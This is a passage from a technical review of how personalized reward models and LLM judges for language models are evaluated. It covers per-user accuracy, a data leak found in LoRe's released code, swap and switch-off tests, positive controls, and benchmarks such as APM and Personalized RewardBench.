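Personalized RM had the best average but did poorly for User 8, scoring 14 points below a separate model for that user. The pooled model scored 35% for User 8, so reversing all its predictions would have scored 65%. Separate models scored 36 points higher than the pooled model for User 8, but 2 and 5 points lower for Users 2 and 3. GPO did best for User 8 but scored below 50% for two other users.

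These per-user figures average 84% for Personalized RM and 72% for GPO, while the main results give 88% and 81%, so the two sets probably come from different training runs. The pattern is still a good reason to report accuracy for minority users separately. When one user in eight gains 36 points and the rest gain nothing, the average rises by only 4.5 points.

### When the model's form rules out opposition

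A model may also be unable to represent users with opposite preferences, whatever data it is trained on. LoRe has this problem when it uses only one scoring function R. The difference between the scores of answers A and B for user u is then w(u) × (R(A) − R(B)). Since the weight w(u) can't be negative, the difference can't be positive for one user and negative for another. If negative weights were allowed, Ana's could be 1 and Ben's −1, and the same function would work for both.

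Eldagla and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated users. For 37% of the distinct answer pairs, at least two users disagreed about which answer was better. With one shared function, LoRe scored 51%, while their model, which allows negative weights, scored 89%.

A second function was enough to close the gap, and LoRe also reached 89% with two. Training can make the second function the reverse of the first, so that R2 = −R1. Ana's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then give 0.4 × R1, and Ben's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.6 × R1. In general, K + 1 functions whose weights are nonnegative and add up to one can rank answers in all the ways that K functions with free weights can. The restriction therefore does little harm if the model has an extra function and training finds the right one. It does the most harm in very small models, which are also attractive when labels are scarce.

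### A starting point for opposed groups

People who want opposite things may still notice the same features. Someone who likes technical answers and someone who hates them both have to be able to recognize one. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* to look for a shared model that adapts quickly to each person.

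They simulated 40 users in four groups, who preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. One of their approaches was federated learning, in which each person's data stays on their own device. Each device trains its own copy of the model, and a server averages the results. The table shows average accuracy before and after 10 further training steps on each user's own choices.

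| Starting model | Four equal groups | Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, trained centrally | 50% → 52% | 60% → 61% |
| Separate model for each true group | 92% → 91% | 92% → 92% |
| Federated average | 50% → 93% | 62% → 62% |
| Federated average, groups sampled evenly | – | 55% → 92% |

With equal groups, the averaged model started at chance and then overtook models trained on each true group. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging reinforces the shared ability to detect the feature while the opposite preferences cancel out, leaving a model that can detect the feature but favors neither preference. With unequal groups, the model favored the majority's preference. Its score gap on pairs it got wrong averaged 27 points, compared with about 2 when the groups were equal, and 10 steps corrected only 2% of its errors.

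Sampling the groups evenly fixed this. Training for twice as many rounds mostly fixed it too, with the ordinary average reaching 91% after the 10 steps. The imbalance therefore slowed learning without preventing it.

In the balanced test, the 60/40 calculation predicts gaps near zero, but the centrally trained pooled model's gaps averaged about 16 points, both on pairs it got right and on pairs it got wrong. Each pair had a label from only one user, so the model could probably memorize individual labels instead of learning the vote share. In datasets without shared pairs, a pooled model can be confident even when it is no more accurate than chance.

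Each simulated user supplied over 1,000 labels, and the groups differed on only two planted traits. On real choices from 34 TL;DR labellers, a version that infers the groups from the data reached 64.4% accuracy after 240 steps, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary average. The gap is about 24 of 1,700 test pairs, from a single training run.

### One assistant for everyone

When an assistant can't tell who is asking, it needs a single policy, or way of choosing answers, for everyone. Shirali and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest average reward across types of user, again minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. They prove that no method can identify this policy from anonymous choices.

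Two populations can choose A equally often and still differ in which single answer has the higher average reward. Suppose that in one made-up population, everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. In another, four out of five people choose A 75% of the time, a gap of 1.1, while the fifth prefers B by a gap of 10 and almost always chooses it. The second population also chooses A about 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75), but its average gap is (4 × 1.1 − 10) / 5, or about −1.1, so the best single answer is B.

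Suppose, then, that every type labels every pair once. Shirali and colleagues show that learning only from unanimous pairs is consistent, which means that it finds the best policy given unlimited data. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one type chooses A over B are exp(that type's gap). Multiplying the odds across types adds up the gaps:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the types' gaps)

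The sum is the average gap times the number of types, so unanimous choices reveal the average. But the method discards every occasion on which the types disagree. In the second population, that is about 99.6% of occasions, because all five types agree only about 0.4% of the time, nearly always on B.

They also prove that no loss of this kind can do better. With more than three types, any consistent loss must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem has several conditions:

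- There is a fixed number of equally common types, and each labels every pair.
- Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The method trains the language model directly on the choices, as direct preference optimization does, with no separate reward model.
- The training penalty depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the new and original language models assign to them.

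Developers can avoid this problem by dropping the third condition. They can train a reward model for each type of labeller, average the models' scores, use the averages to relabel the data, and train the language model on the new labels. This uses all the choices, so personalized reward models can be useful even for a product that never personalizes its answers. But developers need to know each labeller's type and have enough data to learn each type's rewards.

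In an experiment with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the unanimous-only loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers sampled new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the labels they discarded.

### One person, different situations

Ana's own preferences can also conflict. She may want the faith reply when she is grieving and the secular one when she is drafting a message to a colleague. A model that gives her one fixed set of weights and has no information about the situation repeats the 60/40 mistake within a single person. If she wants the faith reply in 60% of cases, the model learns a gap of 0.41 in favor of that reply and gives it every time.

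When different people's preferences conflict, the model needs information about who is asking. Separate models, Personalized RM, weights that can be negative and P-TTT all address this, with the weaknesses described above, and VPL and GPO are meant to. If preferences change with the situation, the model needs information about the circumstances, which a user ID doesn't provide.

MiCRo is designed for the second problem. It trains several reward models together on pooled choices, along with a router, a small network that sets each model's weight based on the prompt. In a second stage, the router also uses extra context, such as the user's instructions. It learns from a limited number of new comparisons by shifting weight toward the reward models that predicted them best. If two reward models start with equal weights and have penalties of 0.2 and 1.2 on a comparison, their new target weights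 are 0.73 and 0.27 at the simplest setting.

Without information about the user, MiCRo treats Ana and Ben identically when they send the same prompt in the same context. The conflicts in two of its training datasets come from different rating criteria, so these datasets don't show how well it handles one person's changing tastes.

Models may use context poorly even when it is stated. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) built test pairs in which the better answer flips when the stated context changes. Models of the time sometimes gave the context too little weight, and training on such pairs improved them greatly. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models applied a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties where they were out of place. Models that followed preferences more faithfully also overapplied them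 more. Neither reasoning ability nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem.

A system that handles both kinds of conflict has to learn how each person's taste varies with the situation, which makes the shortage of labels worse. The median PRISM participant made 19 choices, so dividing them among three situations leaves about six for each.

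## Testing whether the personal part of a model improves prediction

A personalized model can beat a pooled one for reasons unrelated to individual taste, such as extra parameters, more careful tuning, or a flaw in the test data. A sequence of checks can separate these explanations, and it should start with the data because a flaw there spoils every later comparison.

### Splitting by prompt or turn

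The data should be split into training and test sets by whole prompt or conversation turn, not by individual pair. When an annotator picks one of four answers in Community Alignment, that choice produces three pairs, all containing the chosen answer. If two of those pairs go into training and the third into the test set, a model can get the third right by memorizing which answer won. A personalized model gains the most, because it can memorize each annotator's choice even when other people chose differently.

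Eldagla and colleagues held out whole turns in their study of real preferences and whole prompts in their synthetic data. Splitting by prompt is stricter when several people judged the same answers. With a split by turn, one person's judgment of a pair can be in the training data while another person's judgment of the same pair is in the test set, so training already gives the model some information about how popular each answer is.

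### The leak in LoRe's released code

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if both parts contain the same clue to which answer was chosen. Eldagla and colleagues found such a clue in the code that Bose and colleagues released with LoRe. The code stored chosen answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, so the rejected answers reached the model in brackets and quotation marks, and it could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone.

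Held-out accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to about 59% once both answers had the same format, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe builds on. The corrected version also drops 151 of 12,999 turns that had no rejected answer. The 98% was suspiciously high, since people in the small chatbot retest described earlier repeated only 68% of their choices.

The code had a second error. LoRe has an optional penalty meant to keep its scoring functions close to the pretrained model's scoring direction, but the code took the direction from an unrelated internal layer.

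LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues got different results and write that, in private correspondence, Bose and colleagues attributed the difference to the formatting bug. Bose and colleagues seem not to have published a correction or response. The bug also doesn't fully explain the difference, since the published figure is far below 98% and the pooled model could have used the same punctuation but gained little. The code behind the published results may have differed from the released version.

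Researchers could catch this kind of leak by randomly swapping, before any preprocessing, which answer in each pair is marked as chosen, then training and testing as usual. Accuracy should drop to 50%, but the faulty code would still score about 98%. Swapping the labels after preprocessing would miss the leak, because the punctuation would no longer match the labels.

### A pooled model tuned as carefully

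Later papers have rerun LoRe and compared it with their own pooled models. The table gives overall accuracy, averaged over existing and new users. The TL;DR tests used 100 labels per existing user.

| Source | Dataset | Pooled | LoRe | LoRe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 8.5 |
| *One Adapts to Any* (2026) | PRISM | 64.4% | 63.0% | −1.4 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | PRISM | 60.1% | 60.0% | −0.1 |
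| Bose and colleagues | TL;DR | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| *One Adapts to Any* | TL;DR | 67.8% | 68.3% | 0.5 |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | TL;DR | 59.5% | 61.3% | 1.8 |
| Xu and colleagues (the PerSPL paper) | TL;DR | 63.8% | 66.9% | 3.1 |

On PRISM, LoRe's advantage disappeared in both reruns. Neither rerun has accuracy near 98%, so neither seems to be affected by the leak. LoRe kept a lead on TL;DR, but the pooled scores there range from 59.5% to 67.8%, a wider spread than any of LoRe's gains. The pooled model in *One Adapts to Any* also beat the LoRe score that Bose and colleagues published. So the choice of pooled baseline can matter more than the choice of personalized method.

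An unfair comparison can also make personalization look worse than it is. In *P-GenRM* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned reward model beat two personalized methods, VPL and PAL (which describes each person as a mixture of a few prototype users), by 9 to 12 points on Chatbot Arena and 4 to 7 points on PRISM. But differences between the underlying language models can produce gaps like these. When Xu and colleagues tested VPL and PAL, they followed the released code and ran them on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, small models from 2019 and 2022, while their pooled model used features from a much larger one.

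A fair test uses the same base model, data and number of tuning attempts for both models. The number of attempts matters because a chance gain can be mistaken for a real improvement. Eldagla and colleagues found that random starting values alone moved validation accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, while different penalty settings changed it by only about 0.1. They had to start every run from the same values to compare the settings.

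Their own comparison with LoRe does not meet this standard. They tuned their model's penalties on validation data but ran LoRe with its penalty switched off, which they describe as the most favourable setting for it. On Community Alignment, LoRe then fit 99.5% of its training pairs but correctly predicted only 61% of the test pairs, about 3 points below the pretrained reward model. A penalty that pulled LoRe toward that model might well have helped.

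### Switching off the personal part

The next check is to keep the trained model and remove only what is specific to each user. In LoRe, this means giving everyone the average weights, and in VPL, the same vector z. If accuracy doesn't change, any improvement over a pooled model comes from better shared predictions.

Sometimes accuracy doesn't change because the model has learned to predict without using information about the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that this happens in VPL because noisy feedback makes the user vector unstable early in training, and because the reward model can already predict well from the prompt and answer alone.

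A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to depend on information it didn't need. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a model that sorts news articles into categories using other articles from the same user's history. Hiding the history at test time lowered the model's score by 4.8 points. But a model trained without any history scored only 2.3 points below the full model, so more than half of the drop came from the full model's learned dependence on the history. A switch-off test therefore needs a separately trained pooled model for comparison.

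Some tests do show a benefit from user information. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding a user's profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic when the base model was Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gain was 7.4 points, for PAL on lifestyle questions. With roughly 760 to 1,070 examples per topic, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the smaller gains are weak evidence. The benefit also depended on the base model.

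### Using another person's parameters

One way to check whether Ana's personal parameters are specific to her is to score her test pairs with Ben's. If Ben's work equally well, the personal part hasn't learned anything specific to Ana that helps predict her choices.

A drop in accuracy after swapping parameters between users shows that the parameters are specific to each person, but they still may not improve prediction. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied video recommendation models that learn how much each user cares about features such as images, text or music. On one dataset, swapping these weights between users lowered a model's score by 4.6 points. Yet even with each user's own weights, the model scored 0.7 points lower than one that used the same weights for everybody.

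The model computed the personal weights from the same user vector that drove its other recommendations, so the two had adapted to each other. When the researchers gave the weights a separate vector, the loss in performance from swapping them almost disappeared. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a personal component should have to outperform the best non-personal alternative as well as pass a swap test.

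The swap has to happen after training, because if Ana's and Ben's identities are swapped before it, the model learns Ana's taste under Ben's name. Zheng and colleagues also swapped only between users with similar levels of activity, so that differences in the amount of data wouldn't affect the result.

Replacing a user's history with someone else's can change the topics as well as the person. When Romanova and colleagues replaced a user's news history with a random user's, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. It fell by only 3.6 points when the replacement came from a user with similar articles, and by 0.9 points when it was an artificial history assembled from other people's articles to match the original's categories and content. For users who were not in the training data, accuracy was 0.65 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

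The same problem can arise on PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. It would be safer to swap between people who asked about similar topics, or to use prompts that everyone judged.

### Planting a preference to find

When all these checks show no personal benefit, the method may be unable to detect one. A positive control tests this by planting a known personal preference in the data. VPL failed such a control in tests by Wang and colleagues, where it stayed at chance, so we could conclude little about real people if VPL showed no gain on their data.

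It's best to plant preferences of several strengths, because the weakest one the test detects gives a rough idea of how small a real preference it could have found. Zheng and colleagues used four strengths and measured how well the learned weights revealed each user's planted preference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the strength increased, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.89 on one dataset and from 0.64 to 1.00 on another.

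| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model beats a tuned pooled model, and loses accuracy when the personal part is switched off or swapped | It has learned useful individual preferences |
| It beats the pooled model, but switching off the personal part changes nothing | The gain comes from the shared part |
| Swapping users lowers accuracy, but the model doesn't beat the pooled one | The parameters are specific to each user but don't help |
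| There is no gain, and the method finds the planted preference | The data probably contain no preference of that kind and strength |
| There is no gain, and the method misses the planted preference | The method is too weak for this test |

### The Reward Basis Decomposition study

Eldagla and colleagues applied most of these checks to real preferences in November 2026. Their model, Reward Basis Decomposition, builds on a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model and represents each user with shared weights plus a personal deviation. They tested it on 200 Community Alignment users and 1,029 PRISM users.

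On Community Alignment, the model predicted about 67% of held-out choices correctly, 3 points more than the pretrained reward model. Averaged over versions with 1 to 20 scoring functions, the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a single function, the deviations could change a user's predictions only by reversing all of them, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases.

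An overly strong training penalty on the personal part doesn't seem to explain the result, because the part's contribution was still −0.0012 ± 0.0024 without the penalty. Scarce data doesn't seem to explain it either, because there was no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. A typical user had about 135 training pairs, from roughly 45 choices, to determine eight personal weights.

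The "±" figures mostly reflect randomness in training, and the uncertainty from which people and pairs were tested is larger. If switching off the personal part changed the prediction on 5% of the 9,010 test pairs, the choice of pairs alone would add about half a point of uncertainty either way. The study is good evidence against a gain of several points, but it can't rule out a gain of half a point.

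The researchers also trained the shared part on 140 users and then fitted personal deviations for 60 new ones. The shared part alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices.

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy after adaptation | Change from the shared part alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

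On PRISM, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen person's, with a difference of about 0.00. The same was true on Community Alignment. PRISM had far less data per person, so its result is weaker evidence that individual preferences are absent.

### How strong the controls were

The first positive control used the 60 simulated users from the earlier test of negative weights. Each user liked some of ten traits, such as confident wording, and disliked others. All of them judged the same 1,200 answers. If each user had judged answers written for them, a single shared model could have succeeded by recognizing whose answers they were, without learning anyone's taste.

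On one split, a single direction for all users scored 52%, while each user's own direction scored 91%. Averaged over four runs, users' own directions beat other users' directions by 40 points. The method could therefore find large differences in taste when they existed. It was worse at telling users apart, matching only about half of them to the right planted direction.

For the second control, the researchers took the embeddings of real PRISM answers and planted opposite preferences in two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Personal directions reached 88%, compared with 57% for a single direction. A PRISM-sized set of choices per person can therefore be enough to learn a strong, simple preference.

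But the experiment used only two nonzero preference strengths, and accuracy was already at its maximum with the weaker one, so we can't tell how weak a preference the method could detect. Real preferences are likely to be weaker and noisier than the planted ones, since the simulated users never contradicted themselves and the researchers excluded pairs on which those users were nearly indifferent.

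Both controls also planted preferences directly in the reward model's embeddings as linear directions, so they can't show whether those embeddings contain the features that matter to real people. A reward model trained on pooled preferences may have kept what most people like and lost some of what they disagree about. The study used only one such model and would also miss preferences that aren't linear, such as Ana liking humour except when she is grieving.

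Switching off the personal terms after training also can't detect whether they improved the shared part during training. In a separate fit on Community Alignment, the shared direction scored 70.5%, while a single direction from ordinary logistic regression scored 64.9%. Both apply one rule to everyone, so the difference must come from how they were fitted. The personal terms may have absorbed some individual quirks and left a cleaner shared direction. Comparing the model with a pooled one trained under the same penalties could detect this benefit.

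The method Eldagla and colleagues tested found no individual preferences that improved prediction, in two datasets where people had good reason to disagree. They caution that this doesn't show that people lack individual preferences. Accuracy on recorded choices is also only one measure of benefit, and a trial covered later found that personal fine-tuning slightly raised human ratings.

### What an average can hide

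Suppose personalization lowers accuracy from 80% to 78% for nine users in ten and raises it from 35% to 65% for the tenth. Mean accuracy rises by only 1.2 points, from 75.5% to 76.7%, although the model has gone from mostly wrong to mostly right for the tenth user. The mean can also rise when personalization makes predictions much worse for one user, for example if nine users gain 2 points and the tenth loses 15.

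Results also depend on whether they are averaged over pairs, which gives prolific users more weight, or over users, which counts everyone equally. A comparison should use the same average for every method, but the Chatbot Arena table by Xu and colleagues averages over pairs for VPL and PAL and over users for the other methods.

Reporting results for each user is better than reporting only a mean, but small samples exaggerate the differences between users. On PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* reports that its own method is 64.8% accurate overall on existing users and 37.9% accurate for the worst-served tenth of them. Chance alone would produce nearly the same figures if every user had a true accuracy of 64.8% and nine test pairs, so the gap need not mean that the method seriously fails a minority.

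| Users | Reported accuracy | Expected if everyone were equally predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 52.5% |

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* uses roughly nine PRISM test pairs per person, and *One Adapts to Any* may use a different number. Still, these worst-group scores are little evidence that the method serves some people worse than others.

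Romanova and colleagues had the same problem. In their larger model, the tenth of users most affected by a history swap accounted for 51% of the total effect, but the effect was almost exactly as concentrated in a simulation where everyone benefited equally. The concentration alone therefore doesn't show that personal history matters a great deal to a few people.

The remedy is to choose the groups without looking at the test results. Researchers can identify minority users by how often they disagree with others on pairs outside the test set, or rank users on one half of their held-out data and score them on the other. They can then plot each user's gain beside the spread of gains expected from chance.

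Confidence intervals should also treat the user as the unit, because results from the same person tend to be correlated. With 45 test pairs per person, as in the Community Alignment experiment, even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's results would make the correct interval about 1.8 times as wide as one that treats all pairs as independent. A common solution is to bootstrap over users, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of users, keeping each user's pairs together, and recalculating the gain.

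The bootstrap can also resample training runs, but it needs more than a few. Romanova and colleagues had only three. Their bootstrap interval for the 0.9-point advantage over the closest-matched artificial history was 0.1 to 1.8, which excludes zero. A method that accounts for the small number of runs gave an interval of −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

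## Automatic judges and simulated users

Asking Ana to rate every new answer a system writes for her is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. An LLM judge scores or compares answers in place of a person, while a simulated user plays the part of the person and may hold the whole conversation. Both can give high scores to a system that has learned nothing about Ana.

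### When sounding personal is enough

A judge's score for how well an answer suits a particular user can depend on the answer's general quality and on whether it sounds personal, neither of which has anything to do with that user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured both effects in *APM*. They took 100 prompts from a public collection of chats and had Qwen3.5-27B answer each one three times: without special instructions, with an instruction to be warm, and with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. The model never received any information about a user. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answered the same prompts, and gpt-oss-120b rated all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

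| Answers from | General quality | Fit, judge knows nothing about the user | Fit to a random list of traits | Fit to a written persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Large model, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Large model, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Small model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

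Pretending raised the score for fit to a persona from 0.81 to 1.78, although the model had never seen the persona. (The scale starts at 1, so an average of 0.81 presumably means some ratings were zeros.) The larger increase, from 1.90 to 8.89, means less because that judge had no information about the user and could only rate how personal an answer sounded.

Even 1.78 is a very low score, which reflects that the answers mostly didn't fit. But evaluations usually compare systems, and this comparison would favour the system that was pretending. Better writing doesn't explain its advantage, because its general quality score fell. General quality has a separate effect on the fit scores. In the bottom row, the small model scored 16 to 30% lower than the large one on all three measures of fit, although neither model knew anything about the users.

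The swap test from the previous section can also check automatic judges. If answers written for Ana score as well against Ben's profile as against hers, the scores reflect something other than how well the answers fit the user.

### Random links between traits and tastes

Spohn and colleagues built a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), in which this kind of pretence gives no advantage on average. Each simulated user has traits, such as enthusiasm, that show in how they write prompts. Each answer has stylistic qualities, such as persuasiveness. A hidden random table C links the traits to the qualities, so enthusiastic users might like persuasive answers in one run, and in the next they might dislike them or care about casual language instead.

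For each user, the number aᵢ is 1 if they show trait i, −1 if they show its opposite, and 0 if the trait plays no role. Cⱼᵢ is the strength and direction of the link from trait i to quality j, and Jⱼ(y) is the judge's score for how strongly answer y shows quality j. The reward for the answer is

r = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ × Jⱼ(y)

Now let y₀ be an answer from a model that ignores the user's history. The benchmark draws C independently of the user, the prompt and this answer, so we can average C separately from the rest:

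E[r] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ × Jⱼ(y₀)] = 0

The last step holds because positive and negative links are equally likely, so every E[Cⱼᵢ] is zero. Suppose the judge scores an answer 7 for persuasiveness. The answer's reward from enthusiastic users is 7 in a run where they like persuasion and −7 in an equally likely run where they dislike it. If the judge overrates the answer and scores it 9, the rewards are 9 and −9, which still average zero. By a similar argument, an unpersonalized model wins half its comparisons with another unpersonalized model, counting ties as half a win.

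In the earlier test with 100 prompts, a version of this scoring gave all four sets of answers scores between 5.40 and 5.52, where 5.5 is neutral, so fake personalization no longer raised the score.

The proof doesn't make the judge accurate, though. If the judge rates longer answers as more persuasive, a method can get a reward by writing long answers for the users who are supposed to prefer persuasive ones. The method has then learned to tell the users apart without learning to write persuasively.

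The main experiments used 10 traits, 10 qualities and 10 random tables. Each simulated user had one active trait and a history of two prompts. Spohn and colleagues gave the methods 4,000 users to learn from and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The table shows, for each method, the number of users whose answer scored higher than the unpersonalized model's, divided by the number whose answer scored lower.

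| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Put similar users' liked and disliked answers in the prompt | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Put summaries of similar users' preferences in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Turn the history into a learned vector before the prompt | 1.00 | – |
| Routing: predict one style instruction from the history | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the user's true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

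Routing uses a small classifier that reads the user's prompts and picks one of 20 instructions, such as "be persuasive" or "avoid being persuasive". Its ratio of 1.79 means it won about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Knowing the true preference raised this only to 74%. Some prompts, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and the ordinary answer sometimes matches a random preference by chance.

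Routing did better with more evidence about each user. Its ratio rose to 2.21 with four prompts instead of two, and fell to 1.52 with one. It also needed many training users, because the classifier has to learn the arbitrary links from feedback. With 500 training users, the ratio was only 1.23. Training on all 4,000 required scores for 20 candidate answers per user, or 80,000 scores, and a product could hardly ask real people for that many.

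The instructions also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of age bias, from 93% to 79% with routing and to 85% even with the correct style instructions.

APM gives up much realism to get its clean zero, because real traits and tastes aren't linked at random. If people who write long, careful prompts tend to like long, careful answers, a sensible assistant should use that pattern, but APM doesn't reward this. The methods are also given the list of possible style preferences in advance, and no user has a preference outside it. Ana's wish for a faith reply is about content, not style, so the benchmark couldn't represent it.

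The users are also synthetic. The model that rewrites the prompts to show each trait is also the judge, and the simulated preferences never change. A high score on APM is good evidence that a method can infer a hidden preference from how someone writes, but we would need real users to learn whether such preferences are common or strong enough to matter.

### Pairs built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* instead states what each user wants. It starts from LaMP-QA, a dataset of users' questions in which each test question comes with about five criteria for a good answer to that user. For a question about a problem at work, one criterion might be advice on talking to a supervisor. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash wrote a "chosen" answer to meet the user's criteria and a "rejected" answer to avoid them.

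Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored them from 1 to 5, and Gemini-3-Flash rewrote the ones they found unsatisfactory. Depending on the topic, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on the personal criteria and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. General quality was high for both, though the chosen answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 on helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

None of the tested models exceeded 76% accuracy on any topic. In the main test, the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so they could only pick the answer that seemed better in general. The paper nevertheless presents the result as a failure to personalize. If the two answers had been equally good for a typical person, every model should have scored about 50%. A score of 76% therefore measures how much the personal criteria overlap with ordinary good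 advice.

Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 72 to 76% without the true criteria to 98 to 99% with them. This shows that the labels are consistent, although the test was easy for a model that had written the answers to fit those same criteria. It was also the best model without the criteria, and may have had some advantage in recognizing its own work.

In tests that provided the user's history, adding it directly to an ordinary reward model's prompt lowered accuracy. Using a separate model to first infer the user's likely criteria from the history recovered the loss and often gave higher accuracy than using no history. The difficulty seems to be inferring what a person wants from their past requests, since judging answers against a list of criteria is easy.

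To check for shortcuts, the researchers had another model paraphrase all the answers. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2 points, so exact wording didn't matter much. They also tested classifiers that saw only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or only features such as sentence length. These classifiers picked the chosen answer 61 to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. But 65% is well above chance, and several of the reward models scored no higher, so style could explain some of their success.

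A benchmark should also predict which reward model will produce the best assistant. To test this, the researchers used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and Qwen2.5-32B scored the picks against the users' criteria. They also trained the small model with each reward model. The reward models' benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking when picking answers and 0.37 with their ranking when used for training. For two earlier personalized benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

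With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both practical tests. The paper cites narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but most of the uncertainty in the correlation comes from having so few models, and more test questions wouldn't reduce it.

The scoring of these practical tests is better supported. Qwen2.5-32B preferred the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of all 2,830 pairs. However, both were given the criteria, and the people who originally asked the questions never said which answer they preferred.

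### Judges with a description of the person

Most evaluations give the judge a persona rather than a list of personal criteria. The persona is usually a few facts such as age, job and country, and the judge must say what that person would choose. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an early comparison of such judgments with real people's choices. GPT-4, the best judge tested overall, matched the person 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on survey questions about US public opinion, and 59% on reactions to sad news stories, compared with 50% for guessing.

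GPT-4 also reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, which raised its average from about 65% to 72.5%. In that set, one option openly reveals something about its author, so the judge only has to match that detail to the description.

Dong and colleagues blamed "persona sparsity", meaning that the facts in a persona often have no bearing on the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, barely helps predict their favourite drink. One of their tests suggests the problem was severe on PRISM. When they kept only the least important feature of each persona, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at 73%, so it must have been choosing mostly by what people in general would like. On the opinion survey, the same change lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so the persona was of some use there.

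Their remedy was to have the judge rate its certainty out of 100. When GPT-4 gave a rating of 80 or more, it was right on about 90% of PRISM comparisons and 80% of survey questions. Only 12% of all the comparisons and 16% of all the questions received such a rating, and they may be the ones on which nearly everyone would agree. Filtering by certainty makes the remaining judgments more trustworthy, but it could also remove unusual users.

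Human judges had the same difficulty. Dong and colleagues gave crowd workers the descriptions for 300 survey answers and took the majority of three votes, which matched the real person 63% of the time. GPT-4 scored 62%. A judge can therefore often agree with outside annotators while both are often wrong about the person. This limits what *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) can show. Its LLM judges agreed with graduate students 89% of the time about which coding answer a fictional user would prefer, but this figure comes from 24 comparisons, all of them cases on which at least two LLM judges already agreed. Eight further comparisons, with prompts rewritten to suit the user, were inconclusive.

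More recent work gives the judge a record of the person's own decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers, with "neutral" as a third option, then watch replays of their own sessions and explain their choices aloud. Adding eight of a person's past choices and explanations to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting that person's new choices from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness.

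Some of this gain came from using the right person's examples, which beat someone else's by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, averaged over models and settings. Records of what people clicked and how long they looked at it mostly made predictions worse.

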